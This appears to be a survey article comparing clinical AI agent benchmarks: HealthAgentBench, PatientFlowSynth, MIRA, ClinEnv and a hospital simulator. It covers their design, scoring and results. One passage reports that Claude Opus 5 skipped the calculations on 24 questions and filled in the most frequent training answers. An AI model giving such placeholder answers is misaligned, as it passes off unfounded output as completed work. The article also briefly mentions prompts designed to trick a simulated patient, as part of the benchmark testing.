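GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both completed 50.7% of tasks. With so few tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 68%. The rise from 42% to 57.3% between the two versions doesn't measure progress by itself, because their tasks differ. Progress can be measured within the October version, where Claude Opus 5 completed 32% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3%.

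Performance varied far more between kinds of data than between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 found the tumour area in nine of ten tissue slides, but no agent passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the MRI tasks. Agents opened the scans and looked at individual slices, but still disagreed with the reference answers. An agent passes a task with several findings only if it gets all of them right, so it can recognise most abnormalities and still score zero. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also dropped any category in which every agent passed every task, which lowers the overall score.

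One group of tasks used patient data without images and tested how agents handle a large workload. The agents had to answer 51 questions that required calculations from patients' records, first in five batches and then all at once. Claude Opus 5 got 48 right in batches but only 27 in the combined task, where it didn't write the calculations for 24 questions and instead filled in the most frequent answers from the training examples. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the combined task among four copies of itself and got all 51 right.

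Liu, Zhang and colleagues gained this variety by leaving out most of what makes PhysicianBench resemble a consultation. Their agents diagnose, select tissue, check data and build statistical models, but don't treat patients. No task in HealthAgentBench requires an order, so an agent can misread a scan without having to act on that reading.

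## PatientFlowSynth: synthetic charts that differ in one fact

When an agent fails a consultation in PhysicianBench, it may have missed a record, misread one or left something out of its note. These causes are easier to separate if the agent gets the same question about several charts that differ in only one fact. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues at Oracle, which sells EHR software, built *PatientFlowSynth* on this idea and released it in November 2026. It has 18,000 tasks about 225 synthetic patients from Synthea, and agents can read the charts but not change them. Each task gives the agent a claim, such as "the patient received a vaccine at her last visit". The agent must decide whether the chart supports the claim, refutes it, or contains insufficient or conflicting evidence, and it must cite the records behind its answer.

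### One vaccine, four charts

Suppose the question is whether a patient received the HPV vaccine at her most recent completed check-up. The agent first has to find the visit, which FHIR stores as an Encounter resource, and then look for vaccinations linked to it. With invented identifiers, the vaccination record might look like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Immunization",
  "id": "imm-1",
  "status": "completed",
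  "vaccineCode": { "text": "HPV vaccine" },
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
  "encounter": { "reference": "Encounter/visit-7" },
  "occurrenceDateTime": "2024-05-14"
}
```

A program makes the other versions of the chart. To turn the supported claim into a refuted one, it changes "completed" to "not-done" and leaves the record's ID, date and visit as they were.

| HPV records at the visit | Correct label |
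|---|---|
| One marked "completed" | Supported |
| One marked "not-done" | Refuted |
| None with either status | Insufficient evidence |
| One of each, for the same vaccination | Conflicting evidence |

Let S be the set of matching records that support the claim and N the set that refute it. The rule that assigns the label is:

- supported if S ≠ ∅ and N = ∅
- refuted if S = ∅ and N ≠ ∅
- insufficient evidence if S = N = ∅
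- conflicting evidence if S ≠ ∅ and N ≠ ∅

The program applies this rule to each event separately and treats two records as the same event if they share an identifier. Otherwise, it would treat the chart of a patient who declined a vaccine and later changed her mind as conflicting.

Four in five tasks contain two claims, and the agent must label each claim and then the pair. A pair has supporting evidence only if both claims do, but evidence against either claim counts against the pair. So if one claim has evidence both for and against it and the other has none, the pair counts as refuted, which not every doctor would accept.

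Each patient's chart has 32 versions, one for each combination of four states for the first claim, four for the second, and the presence or absence of an irrelevant record that might distract the agent. Some questions need a visit lookup first and others don't, which brings the total to 80 tasks per patient.

### What the status fields mean

An agent can find the right record and still misread it, because many FHIR resources have a status field that changes what the rest of the record means. An order for a drug doesn't show that the patient got it, and even a MedicationAdministration, the record of giving a drug, can have the status "not-done", according to HL7's *Resource MedicationAdministration*. Vaccinations have their own resource type. HL7's *Resource Immunization* makes the link from a vaccination to a visit optional, so in a real chart a search by visit may miss a vaccination given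 at that visit.

An agent can misread lab results in similar ways. HL7's *ObservationStatus* defines "entered-in-error" as a withdrawn record that should never have existed. A withdrawn HIV test provides no information about the patient, so it doesn't count as a negative test. A "cancelled" result means staff never started or finished the measurement, so PatientFlowSynth counts it as refuting the claim that the chart has a result. A "final" result normally supports that claim, but not if its value is missing.

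These are the benchmark's own rules for particular claims, and Cuturrufo and colleagues don't present them as universal clinical definitions.

### Checking charts as families

The versions of a chart that share a question form a family. Before adding a task, the program runs a fixed series of searches on that task's version of the chart and confirms that they produce the stored answer. This check can detect a wrong answer key, but Cuturrufo and colleagues showed that it doesn't detect an unfair comparison.

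The researchers planted faults in 192 families by changing the wording of a question, the ID of an important record, or an unrelated record in some of the charts. The task-by-task check accepted all 1,536 altered versions, because each was still a valid task with a correct answer. A second check compared the members of each family with one another. It rejected all 192 faulty families and accepted 192 sound ones.

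The second check matters because these faults would undermine the comparison. For example, if the refuted chart also came with a differently worded question, nobody could tell whether the vaccine record or the wording caused an agent's mistake. The experiment shows that the check detects such faults, but not how often they occur in practice.

*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) also uses matched pairs, but it keeps the database fixed and changes the question, so that only one version can be answered from the records. Agents did substantially worse on the unanswerable questions. Changing the question is simpler than editing a chart, but the differences between the two questions could account for some of the difference in score.

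### Strict success

The main score in PatientFlowSynth is strict success, which requires much more than the right label. Let y be the correct answer and ŷ the agent's answer. C is the set of records it cites, O is the set it saw in search results, and 𝒲 contains the accepted sets of evidence. The agent succeeds only if:

ŷ = y, C ∈ 𝒲, C ⊆ O, and every required search was complete

The citations must match an accepted set exactly, so one extra or missing record means failure. The search requirement is for claims about absence, because an agent can't know that a chart has no record of a vaccine until it has searched everywhere the record should be.

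In one example, the agent had to check for a haemoglobin result at the latest follow-up visit and for a flu vaccination on a certain date. The visit had a haemoglobin record marked "final" but with no value. The agent correctly answered "insufficient evidence" for the first claim and "supported" for the second. But it cited only the vaccination, and it hadn't limited its haemoglobin search to that visit. It got full marks for its answer but failed on strict success.

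### One sentence about finished visits

In FHIR Release 4, which PatientFlowSynth uses, a visit that has ended has the status "finished", and HL7's *EncounterStatus* lists no "completed" status. An agent that reads "most recent completed check-up" literally and searches for visits with the status "completed" will find none. The same search would work in Release 5, where HL7's *Encounter Status* includes "completed".

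Cuturrufo and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt explains this. They ran 3,600 matched pairs of tasks, 16 per patient. One task in each pair used ordinary wording, and the other added that FHIR records a completed visit as "finished". Both tasks used the same chart, tools and settings. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

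| Measure | Ordinary wording | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 61.5% | 73.0% |
| Citations sufficient for the correct answer | 68.2% | 93.8% |
| Both | 52.6% | 69.9% |
| Strict success | 40.7% | 51.3% |

One sentence about a naming convention raised strict success by 10.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 12.8). This fits the pattern in MedAgentBench, where models often lacked knowledge of the system's conventions more than they lacked ability.

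### Right answers from failed searches

The added sentence seemed to lower Luna's accuracy on the 900 pairs where the chart had insufficient evidence for the main claim. Luna labelled 49.2% of these correctly with ordinary wording and 29.3% with the added sentence.

The search logs suggest why. With ordinary wording, Luna often failed to find the visit. It then had nothing to go on and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct. The published counts allow a split between the cases where it found the visit and those where it didn't:

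| | Ordinary wording | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Found the visit | 661 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Correct label after finding the visit | 208 of 661 (31%) | 264 of 900 (29%) |
| Correct label without finding the visit | 235 of 239 (98%) | No such cases |

Luna was almost always right when it hadn't found the visit and usually wrong when it had. The added sentence fixed Luna's search for the visit, which exposed how badly the model interpreted incomplete records. In the 661 pairs where Luna found the visit both times, the sentence made almost no difference to its labels (−1.4 points, with an interval from −4.7 to 1.8). This comparison doesn't prove the cause, because cases where an agent finds the visit may differ from cases where it doesn't, but the numbers are hard to explain otherwise.

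Altogether, 226 labels went from correct to incorrect. In 169 of these cases, Luna now labeled a diagnosis or lab result "supported" when the evidence didn't count under the rules.

These lucky answers did not inflate strict success, because an agent that never found the visit couldn't cite it. On the same 900 pairs, strict success rose from 18.6% to 24.6%. A hospital that checked only labels on incomplete charts would have concluded that the sentence made the agent worse, and might have removed it. The empty answers in FHIR-AgentBench carry the same risk.

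### Other models and other advice

Cuturrufo and colleagues repeated the experiment on 48 new synthetic patients with Luna and with GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-priced model in the series. They also tried three models from other developers:

| Model | Patients | Strict success, ordinary wording | Strict success, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (main experiment) | 225 | 40.7% | 51.3% |
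| GPT-5.6 Luna (repeat) | 48 | 37.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48 | 35.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24 | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48 | 18.2% | 14.6% |

Both OpenAI models improved but became worse at recognising insufficient evidence. Terra's correct labels on those cases fell from 283 to 180 out of 384. With ordinary wording, Terra had found the visit in only 186 of these cases, and it labelled 188 of the other 198 correctly.

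The changes for the last three models are small enough to be chance. Qwen already found the visit 99.5% of the time, so the sentence helped it little. The settings and groups of patients differed, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. It also includes none of the strongest models of late 2026.

Other advice had mixed effects. In another test, the prompt included either a short, relevant note about a status field or an irrelevant note of the same length. Relevant notes raised strict success by 6.8 points on average, but the note about lab results lowered it slightly for both models. That note explained which statuses allow a usable result but omitted the rule that the result must also have a value. On 32 charts with insufficient evidence, Luna wrongly answered "supported" 3 times with the irrelevant note and 15 times with the incomplete one. The type of record could explain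 part of the difference, but the result is still a good reason to test written guidance before giving it to an agent.

Scores also dropped sharply when a question needed one more step, such as going from a visit to a procedure and then to a related diagnosis. Even with the added sentence, Luna achieved strict success on only 13.1% of these tasks with one claim and 7.3% of those with two.

### Edited charts of real patients

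To test whether the method works beyond Synthea, Cuturrufo and colleagues applied it to 74 patients from the public MIMIC-IV sample. The program edited these charts to create the four states for questions about lab results and procedures. This time the prompt explained every search and citation requirement, and the agent didn't have to find a visit. In half the runs, the prompt also explained what each status counts as.

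With that explanation, strict success rose from 62.7% to 97.1% for Luna and from 62.5% to 99.2% for Terra. Almost all of their earlier failures had come from not knowing the rules. The two models recognised insufficient evidence in 1 of 296 cases without the explanation and in all 296 with it.

These scores are much higher than those on the synthetic charts, but the questions were different and the prompts revealed far more about the answers, so the gap doesn't show that real charts are easier. Cuturrufo and colleagues say the result measures how well models follow supplied rules on edited charts, and they don't expect it to predict performance at another institution.

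PatientFlowSynth also describes limits to its main results. The 18,000 tasks come from 18 templates and three sets of rules, so they represent far fewer than 18,000 separate clinical problems. Allowing for the choice of templates as well as patients widened the interval around the 10.6-point improvement from 8.4–12.8 to 4.1–19.4. Even the wider interval doesn't account for differences between hospitals or in how the question is phrased. The four states are also equally common by design, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would encounter a conflicting chart in practice.

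### When two clinicians would score zero

Two clinical reviewers labelled 24 of the edited charts without seeing the answers. They agreed with each other on 22. One matched the benchmark's labels on 22 charts and the other on all 24. This supports the rules, though the reviewers had received definitions and examples first. In an earlier review of 20 cases, a doctor matched 19 of the labels but raised concerns about 11 cases, mostly because the display made it hard to tell a missing result from a negative one.

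The two reviewers also chose the records that justified each label. One chose the same clinical records as the benchmark in all 24 cases, and the other did so in 23. But neither listed the visit itself, which the benchmark requires, so both would have scored 0 out of 24 on exact citations.

Models lose points in the same way. In another experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave Terra all the relevant records and the full rules. Terra labelled all 384 cases correctly but cited exactly the right records in only 56. In the other 328, it left out only the visit record. Most of these omissions seem harmless, because a doctor checking the answer could probably follow the link from the vaccination to the visit.

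The search requirement has a similar effect. The grader at first rejected some searches that were equivalent to the expected ones but written differently. When Cuturrufo and colleagues accepted these, 1,301 failures became successes. The benefit of the added sentence rose from 10.6 to 17.7 points for Luna in the main experiment and barely changed for Terra. The direction of the main finding therefore holds, but its size depends on how the grader defines a complete search.

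Strict success is a good measure of whether an agent's work can be traced and checked. The separate scores for answers, citations and searches are worth reading alongside it, because strict success is a poor estimate of how often the agent is right.

### Synthetic records or real ones

PatientFlowSynth depends on knowing the right answer for certain, and the best argument for synthetic records is that they provide this certainty. *Synthetic Hospital* points out that when a model's answer differs from a real chart, the model may be wrong or the chart may be incomplete.

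Because the charts are synthetic and expose no real patient's data, Cuturrufo and colleagues could publish 15,280 tasks about 191 patients. They held back another 34 patients, so models trained on the public set can be tested on patients that weren't in their training data. There are no scores yet for models trained on the public set, since the main experiment compared two prompts on all 225 patients.

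Individual synthetic charts can look convincing. Ten physicians each judged five synthetic charts from *Synthetic Hospital* and five real ones, and identified the source correctly 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But before the test, the designers converted the real charts to the synthetic format and removed sections that only one kind contained. The result therefore shows that the medical content was plausible, but not that the synthetic charts were as messy as those doctors normally see. The designers acknowledge that they didn't simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors.

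Synthea has had a different problem, in that its patients' care goes too much according to plan. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared 1.2 million of these patients with real quality statistics from Massachusetts. None of the synthetic patients had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, while the real rate was 2.9%. Only 0.7% died within 30 days of being admitted with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, compared with 7% of real patients. The software reproduced the population and the usual services fairly well, but not what happens when care departs from the guidelines.

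In a more recent paper from another Oracle team, *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) compared a Synthea-based test for finding overdue care with totals from a real patient population. In the real data, race was unknown for 65% of patients and language for 64%, while the synthetic data had far fewer gaps in these fields. But 79% of the evidence about the care itself was missing from the synthetic records, compared with 67% in the real data, so deleting fields at random wouldn't make the synthetic charts realistic. Every version the team tried passed their existing quality checks, including one they had made unrealistic on purpose.

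It is also hard to say how much this inflates scores. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested how well models list the drugs of 200 Synthea patients, treats its scores as upper bounds because real records contain transcription errors, missing fields and local codes. It also treats them as lower bounds because its grader rejects "metformin 500mg" when the record has "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet". Easy records raise the score and strict grading lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

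Synthetic charts seem better for studying how agents read a status field. The finding about lucky answers depended on knowing that the evidence was really missing, which an ordinary hospital chart can rarely guarantee. But PatientFlowSynth adds its gaps and contradictions one at a time to charts that are otherwise in order. An agent that handles each one alone could still fail on a chart that has several, along with local codes and a drug named only in free text.

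Editing real charts has some of the advantages of both, but only where the records contain the fields the rules need. For the MIMIC-IV charts, Cuturrufo and colleagues had to leave out every question about diagnoses, because their rule depends on whether a diagnosis has been confirmed and that field was empty in the hospital's records.

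## MIRA and ClinEnv: cases that unfold as the agent acts

When an agent in PhysicianBench orders a drug, the server adds a record to the chart, but nothing happens to the patient. Ordering potassium doesn't raise the patient's potassium level, and ordering a blood test never produces a result. This matters little in a consultation that ends with the specialist's reply. But emergency doctors order tests to decide what to do next, so an agent doing their work needs an environment that responds. MIRA and ClinEnv reveal real hospital cases step by step as the agent asks for information. The Clinical Environment Simulator goes further by calculating how patients' conditions change.

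### The missing-result problem

A stored chart contains results only for tests that doctors ordered. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limitation with the case of a woman who came to hospital with chest pain and fatigue. Her haemoglobin was low and her red blood cells were small, which often means a lack of iron. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, sensibly requested iron studies, but the simulated laboratory replied that it had no results because the test "was not ordered or did not result for this patient".

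A designer can refuse such a request, return a normal value or generate a result, and each choice introduces a bias.

Refusing requests for tests that the original doctors didn't order favours agents that investigate the way those doctors did. It also hints at what the doctors suspected. They would probably have ordered a chest CT if they had suspected a blood clot in the lung, so an agent that learns there was no CT gets a clue that a doctor at the bedside wouldn't have.

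A normal value would often be right for a test unrelated to the illness, but it would hide any problem the original doctors didn't test for. The woman with anaemia later received iron tablets, and normal iron studies would have been evidence against prescribing them.

A language model could generate a result that fits the rest of the chart. But if the model is given the diagnosis, it may produce textbook results that make the case too easy. Without the diagnosis, it may produce results that contradict it.

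In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) give their agent, MIRA, "N/A" for any test missing from the record instead of generating a result. A referee criticised this as unrealistic. In the published *Peer Review File*, Ferber and colleagues reply that the agent then has to work under uncertainty, as doctors do when a laboratory machine breaks down or a blood sample spoils. They also argue that generated results would be very hard to check, and that in a patient who takes 26 drugs, a small mistake about the drugs' effects could distort every later decision.

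Their second argument is more convincing, because a machine can break down regardless of the diagnosis, whereas gaps in the chart depend on what the doctors suspected.

How much a missing result matters depends on the test. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, removed results from the cases they gave to Decision2Care, an agent that picks from fixed options instead of writing text. Its accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points without lipase and amylase, two blood tests for an inflamed pancreas. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference.

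### MIRA: from the first symptom to admission

Ferber and colleagues published MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and plans with an o1-series model. It works with a HAPI FHIR server and records from MIMIC-IV, and it questions a simulated patient, as the doctor agent in AgentClinic did.

Each case begins with one line giving the patient's main symptom. In a case of appendicitis, MIRA typically takes a history, makes a plan, requests the examination findings, orders blood tests and then a scan, starts medication, books the operation and admits the patient. It sends its requests to the server in FHIR format and gets back the matching findings from the real record. MIRA can choose from 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests, 176 microbiology tests and more than 80,000 procedures. It has to finish after 20 turns of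 conversation.

The environment contains only the first value of each test from the first 24 hours, so MIRA can't repeat a test to see whether a treatment worked. The agent uncovers more of the case as it acts, but its actions don't affect the patient's condition.

MIRA correctly diagnosed 510 of 574 emergency cases (88.9%). Each patient had one of eight diseases. MIRA recognised 146 of 148 cases of appendicitis, but only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias.

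These cases were clearer than many that emergency doctors see. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched their main diagnosis at discharge, and they excluded patients without essential findings, such as chest imaging for pneumonia. Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and removed 26 that lacked important information. This selection limits the harm from refusing tests, since the decisive results are usually available. But it also excludes patients whom the emergency doctors initially misdiagnosed, for whom the choice of tests may matter most.

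Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, also criticises the clean, complete data and points out that MIRA works only with text. It can't process a patient's tone of voice or a scan. Ferber and colleagues add that GPT-4o's training data may have included MIMIC-IV, so the scores could be an upper bound.

### Ten physicians in the same sandbox

Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with two groups of physicians on 311 of the cases. The first group consisted of four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital who had practised for 7 to 11 years. The second had four residents, one of them newly qualified, a radiologist, and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. Each case went to only one physician in each group.

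The physicians chatted with the same simulated patient as MIRA and used the same tools, on a screen designed to resemble commercial record software. They ticked boxes to order tests and filled in a table to prescribe drugs. They had no limit on conversation turns.

| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
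| Share of the hospital's blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

MIRA's lead over the board-certified group is about 30 cases, too many to attribute to chance, but it is less clear whether this shows better medical judgement. Ferber and colleagues included only cases in which the original emergency doctors had made a matching diagnosis, so doctors at the bedside could diagnose these patients. Experienced physicians in the sandbox missed 22% of them. They couldn't see or touch the patient, and they may have tried less hard with a simulated one. One referee objected that the task suited an AI agent better than a human.

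The screen could also explain part of the gap in blood tests. Doctors normally order a full blood count as one item, but the designers left out such panels to make the task harder for the agent. To order the roughly 36 values that the hospital had measured per patient, a physician would have had to tick each one separately, while a language model can list 20 tests almost as easily as two.

Another referee worried that MIRA was more accurate only because it ordered more tests. Ferber and colleagues answer that the extra tests were mostly cheap blood tests, that the physicians requested slightly more imaging, and that MIRA still ordered only about half of the blood tests the hospital had done. They also measured how closely each set of requests matched the hospital's. If A is the set of tests requested and D the set in the record, then:

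distance = 1 − |A ∩ D| / (|A ∩ D| + 2|A \ D| + |D \ A|)

A test that isn't in the record counts twice as heavily as a missed one. For blood tests, MIRA's distance was 0.607 and the board-certified group's was 0.784, so MIRA was closer to the hospital's record. A smaller distance isn't necessarily better, though, because the measure penalizes leaving out recorded tests even when they weren't needed for the diagnosis. If the record has 36 blood values, an agent that orders 18 of them and nothing else has a distance of 0.5, while a physician who reaches the same diagnosis with nine of them has a distance of 0.75.

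### Scoring the treatment

Treatment is harder to score than diagnosis because competent doctors often treat the same illness differently. In an early version of the paper, MIRA correctly listed 94.6% of the drugs that patients took at home, compared with 5.1% for the physicians. The physicians had written "continue home meds", as many do in practice, and the scoring gave them no credit for it. After a referee objected, Ferber and colleagues gave the phrase full credit. In the published paper, MIRA listed 95.2% of the home drugs, and 99.6% of the drugs it listed were correct.

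The hospital record was the standard for operations and other procedures. MIRA requested 53.5% of the recorded procedures, and the board-certified physicians requested 38.3%. For new drugs, the standard was current guidelines, because the patients' treatment dated from 2008 to 2019. An LLM judged whether each prescription followed the guidelines, and a physician agreed with 94.5% of a sample of its judgments. Among patients whom both MIRA and the board-certified physicians had diagnosed correctly, MIRA's adherence was on average 35 percentage points higher. As with the home drugs, some of this gap may reflect how fully each side wrote out its orders.

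A physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients. None had a severe drug interaction, an allergy conflict or a dose unsuitable for the patient's kidney function. With only 56 patients, though, the check could have missed a problem that affects up to about 5% of patients.

All 574 patients had been admitted to hospital, so their cases couldn't show whether MIRA would send anyone home. To test this, Ferber and colleagues wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) based on 20 real patients. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with 9 of the 42 who didn't. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they would still strain a hospital with few free beds.

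### A patient who remembers everything

MIRA's simulated patient is a language model that answers from the history in the hospital's notes. It says it doesn't know when a question goes beyond them. When Ferber and colleagues rephrased 622 questions, the answers stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. The simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis prematurely in 933 conversations, or in response to 880 prompts designed to trick it.

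These checks show that the simulated patient sticks to the notes, but not that it behaves like a real patient. A doctor wrote the notes after sorting the relevant symptoms from the rest, and one referee called the simulated patient a "perfect historian". Such notes can be very informative. On similar cases, Bao and colleagues found that Decision2Care ranked the correct disease first in 71% of runs from the history alone, compared with 93% after all the tests. It had only 12 diseases and "other" to choose from, but Bao and colleagues had already removed cases in which the history disclosed the diagnosis.

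Ferber and colleagues also tested MIRA with more difficult patients, such as ones who were anxious, convinced they had cancer, or able to speak only German or French. Diagnostic accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 10 points, depending on the type of patient. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers called MIRA's performance stable. But each type of patient was tested in only 80 cases, too few to rule out a substantial drop.

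Other designers handle gaps in the notes differently. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), the simulated patient may invent a small detail that a patient would obviously know. This makes the conversation more natural, but an invented detail can mislead the doctor. The simulated patients in *MentalHospital* (2026) must cite evidence from the case for every reply, so a reviewer can trace its source. This safeguard seems easy to add to any test of this kind.

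### Later scores for MIRA's successor

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapted MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers. This version, which Bao and colleagues call MIRA-v2, keeps the simulated patient but leaves out FHIR, because its purpose is to study diagnosis. In November 2026, Bao and colleagues ran it with newer models:

| Agent and model | Cases | Correct diagnosis | Median time per case | Cost per case |
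|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA, GPT-4o (June) | 574, eight diseases | 88.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | 546, twelve diseases | 86.1% | 93 seconds | 3.8 cents |
| MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | 546, twelve diseases | 89.9% | 92 seconds | 12.7 cents |
| MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 | 546, twelve diseases | 91.7% | 100 seconds | 14.6 cents |
| Decision2Care | 546, twelve diseases | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | 0.2 cents |

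The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because the cases differ. Still, Claude Sonnet 5 is a far stronger model than GPT-4o, so its modest lead suggests that some of the remaining errors have little to do with medical ability. Decision2Care gave 144 wrong answers on cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and 103 of them were a closely related diagnosis, gallstones without inflammation. Pneumonia was difficult for every agent, and even Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed only 53% of those cases correctly.

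### ClinEnv: a hospital stay in stages

Lu and colleagues extended the simulation from the first day to the whole hospital stay. ClinEnv, from June 2026, contains 3,509 admissions from MIMIC-IV, divided into 9,297 stages. Most stages end with a decision the hospital's doctors made, such as starting a drug or performing an endoscopy. In the final stage, the agent must give the diagnoses. The data come from MIMIC-IV's tables, not from a FHIR server.

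Claude Sonnet 4.6 built ClinEnv's cases by reading the discharge notes, picking out the decisions and placing each one in the timeline. A program then copied the drug names and diagnosis codes from the hospital's records. ClinEnv has 35 times as many cases as PhysicianBench because nobody had to write or annotate them by hand.

At each stage, the agent can query a patient, a nurse, a laboratory and an archive of earlier hospital stays. GPT-5.4-mini plays all four roles, each with access to only part of the record. The agent makes one request per turn and has up to 60 turns before it must commit to its decisions.

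ClinEnv helps the agent by telling it how many decisions of each type to submit. In the anaemia case, the first stage asked for one procedure, so the agent didn't have to judge whether the patient needed one. After each stage, the environment also reveals what the hospital's doctors decided and continues from those decisions. This keeps the later records consistent with the case, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

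The simulated people can also be wrong. The woman with anaemia had an endoscopy in the first stage, but when the agent asked her about it in the second, she said she didn't think she'd had one. The nurse found no record of it either. The parts of the record available to them apparently didn't include the procedure, but a real patient or nurse would probably have known about it.

### What a score of 0.31 means

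Lu and colleagues compare each of the agent's decisions with what the hospital did. For a drug, the agent must first choose the right action (start, stop, switch or adjust). If it does, it earns 1 point for choosing the same drug as the hospital, 0.8 for a drug from the same chemical subgroup, and less for more distant relatives. The hospital gave the woman ferrous gluconate and the agent chose ferrous sulfate, another iron salt in the same subgroup, which earns 0.8.

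For diagnoses and procedures, a program with a language model's help turns the agent's answer into an ICD code. Let Â contain that code and all the broader categories above it, and let A* contain the same for the correct code. The score is:

2|Â ∩ A*| / (|Â| + |A*|)

An answer in the right category but with the wrong subtype therefore gets partial credit. Because the agent submits exactly as many decisions as the answer key contains, the overall score, called decision F1, is in effect the average credit per decision within a stage. These are the results for five of the seven models:

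| Model | Overall | Diagnoses | Procedures | Drugs | Lab requests with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 60% |

GPT-5.4 wasn't OpenAI's newest model even in June 2026, so today's best models might do considerably better.

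Treatment scores fell steeply as cases went on. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 0.21 at the first treatment stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. Its requests for information rose from about four per stage to more than 50, but the share of key facts it collected stayed near 45%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by clinical reasoning, not by access to information. In support, they report almost no correlation between the facts an agent collected in a stage and its score there (r = 0.08). But GPT-5.4 collected 89% of the nurse's facts and only 25% of the laboratory facts, so missing information could still explain some of its poor decisions.

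The low scores also reflect how hard it is to guess what one particular team did. In the anaemia case, the third decision was to start tramadol for rib pain, and another doctor might well have chosen a different painkiller. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative can count as a miss. They report no scores for physicians, so it is unclear whether 0.31 is poor or close to what a doctor from another hospital would get. MIRA does include a comparison with physicians, which, though flawed, is its main advantage over ClinEnv.

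The missing-result problem also affects the scoring, because ClinEnv counts a request for an unavailable test as waste. Many of these requests probably are wasteful, especially from the weaker models. But iron studies are a standard test for a patient with small red blood cells, and an agent's request for them counts as waste only because the hospital's doctors didn't order them.

### The Clinical Environment Simulator: patients who get worse

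In MIRA and ClinEnv, a bad decision lowers the agent's score but never harms the patient. *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an environment in which bad decisions would harm patients. A "patient engine" simulates how a disease progresses and responds to treatment, while a "hospital engine" tracks beds, staff workloads and equipment. A patient who waits too long for a test can deteriorate, and extensive tests for one patient can use up capacity that others need. Luo and colleagues would also test agents with simultaneous emergencies and system failures, and score them on both patient outcomes and how well the hospital runs.

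Seoul National University Hospital and Harvard Medical School presented a platform of this kind in June 2026, according to HLTH's *SNUH and Harvard Launch First Virtual Hospital for Medical AI Validation* (2026). mHealthSpot's *Medical AI gets its own flight simulator for training* describes the platform's patient engine as combining real records with disease templates written by specialists.

*Asclepius* (2026), which tested an agent on the simulator, describes a standard test as a six-hour emergency shift with twelve patients, divided into 72 turns of five simulated minutes. In each turn, the simulator checks for new arrivals, assigns beds, carries out the agent's orders and updates the patients' vital signs. Each case has a correct diagnosis, a list of essential actions and a hidden threshold for deterioration.

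A simulated patient can change in response to treatment, but the results then depend on the simulator being right. A real chart may have gaps, but the events in it did happen. If a disease template omits a valid treatment, the patient could get worse even though the agent treated them well. Such errors are more likely to affect agents that take unusual but sound approaches. The MIRA paper makes a similar argument against generating even a single laboratory result.

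The two engines are probably not equally reliable. Beds are fairly easy to simulate, since a bed is either free or occupied. Predicting how someone with several illnesses will respond to a new drug is much harder. The simulator is therefore likely to be more reliable for testing whether an agent sees the sickest patient first than for testing how it chooses between two reasonable treatments. Stored charts can't test how an agent prioritizes patients, so even a rough simulation of that would be useful.

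Designers could check part of the patient engine by hiding real laboratory results and comparing them with the engine's predictions. This method doesn't work for predictions about treatments a patient never received, because the chart has no results to compare them with. Designers would need evidence from trials with real patients to check those predictions.

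## CHI-Bench and FHIR-AgentEval: administrative work with rules and other parties

In MIRA and ClinEnv, the agent deals with a patient and the hospital's own staff, and mostly needs medical knowledge. But much of the work around treatment is administrative, such as booking appointments, getting insurers to agree to pay for scans, and phoning patients who have stopped coming. This work follows written rules that a doctor may never have read, and people outside the hospital hold some of the information it requires.

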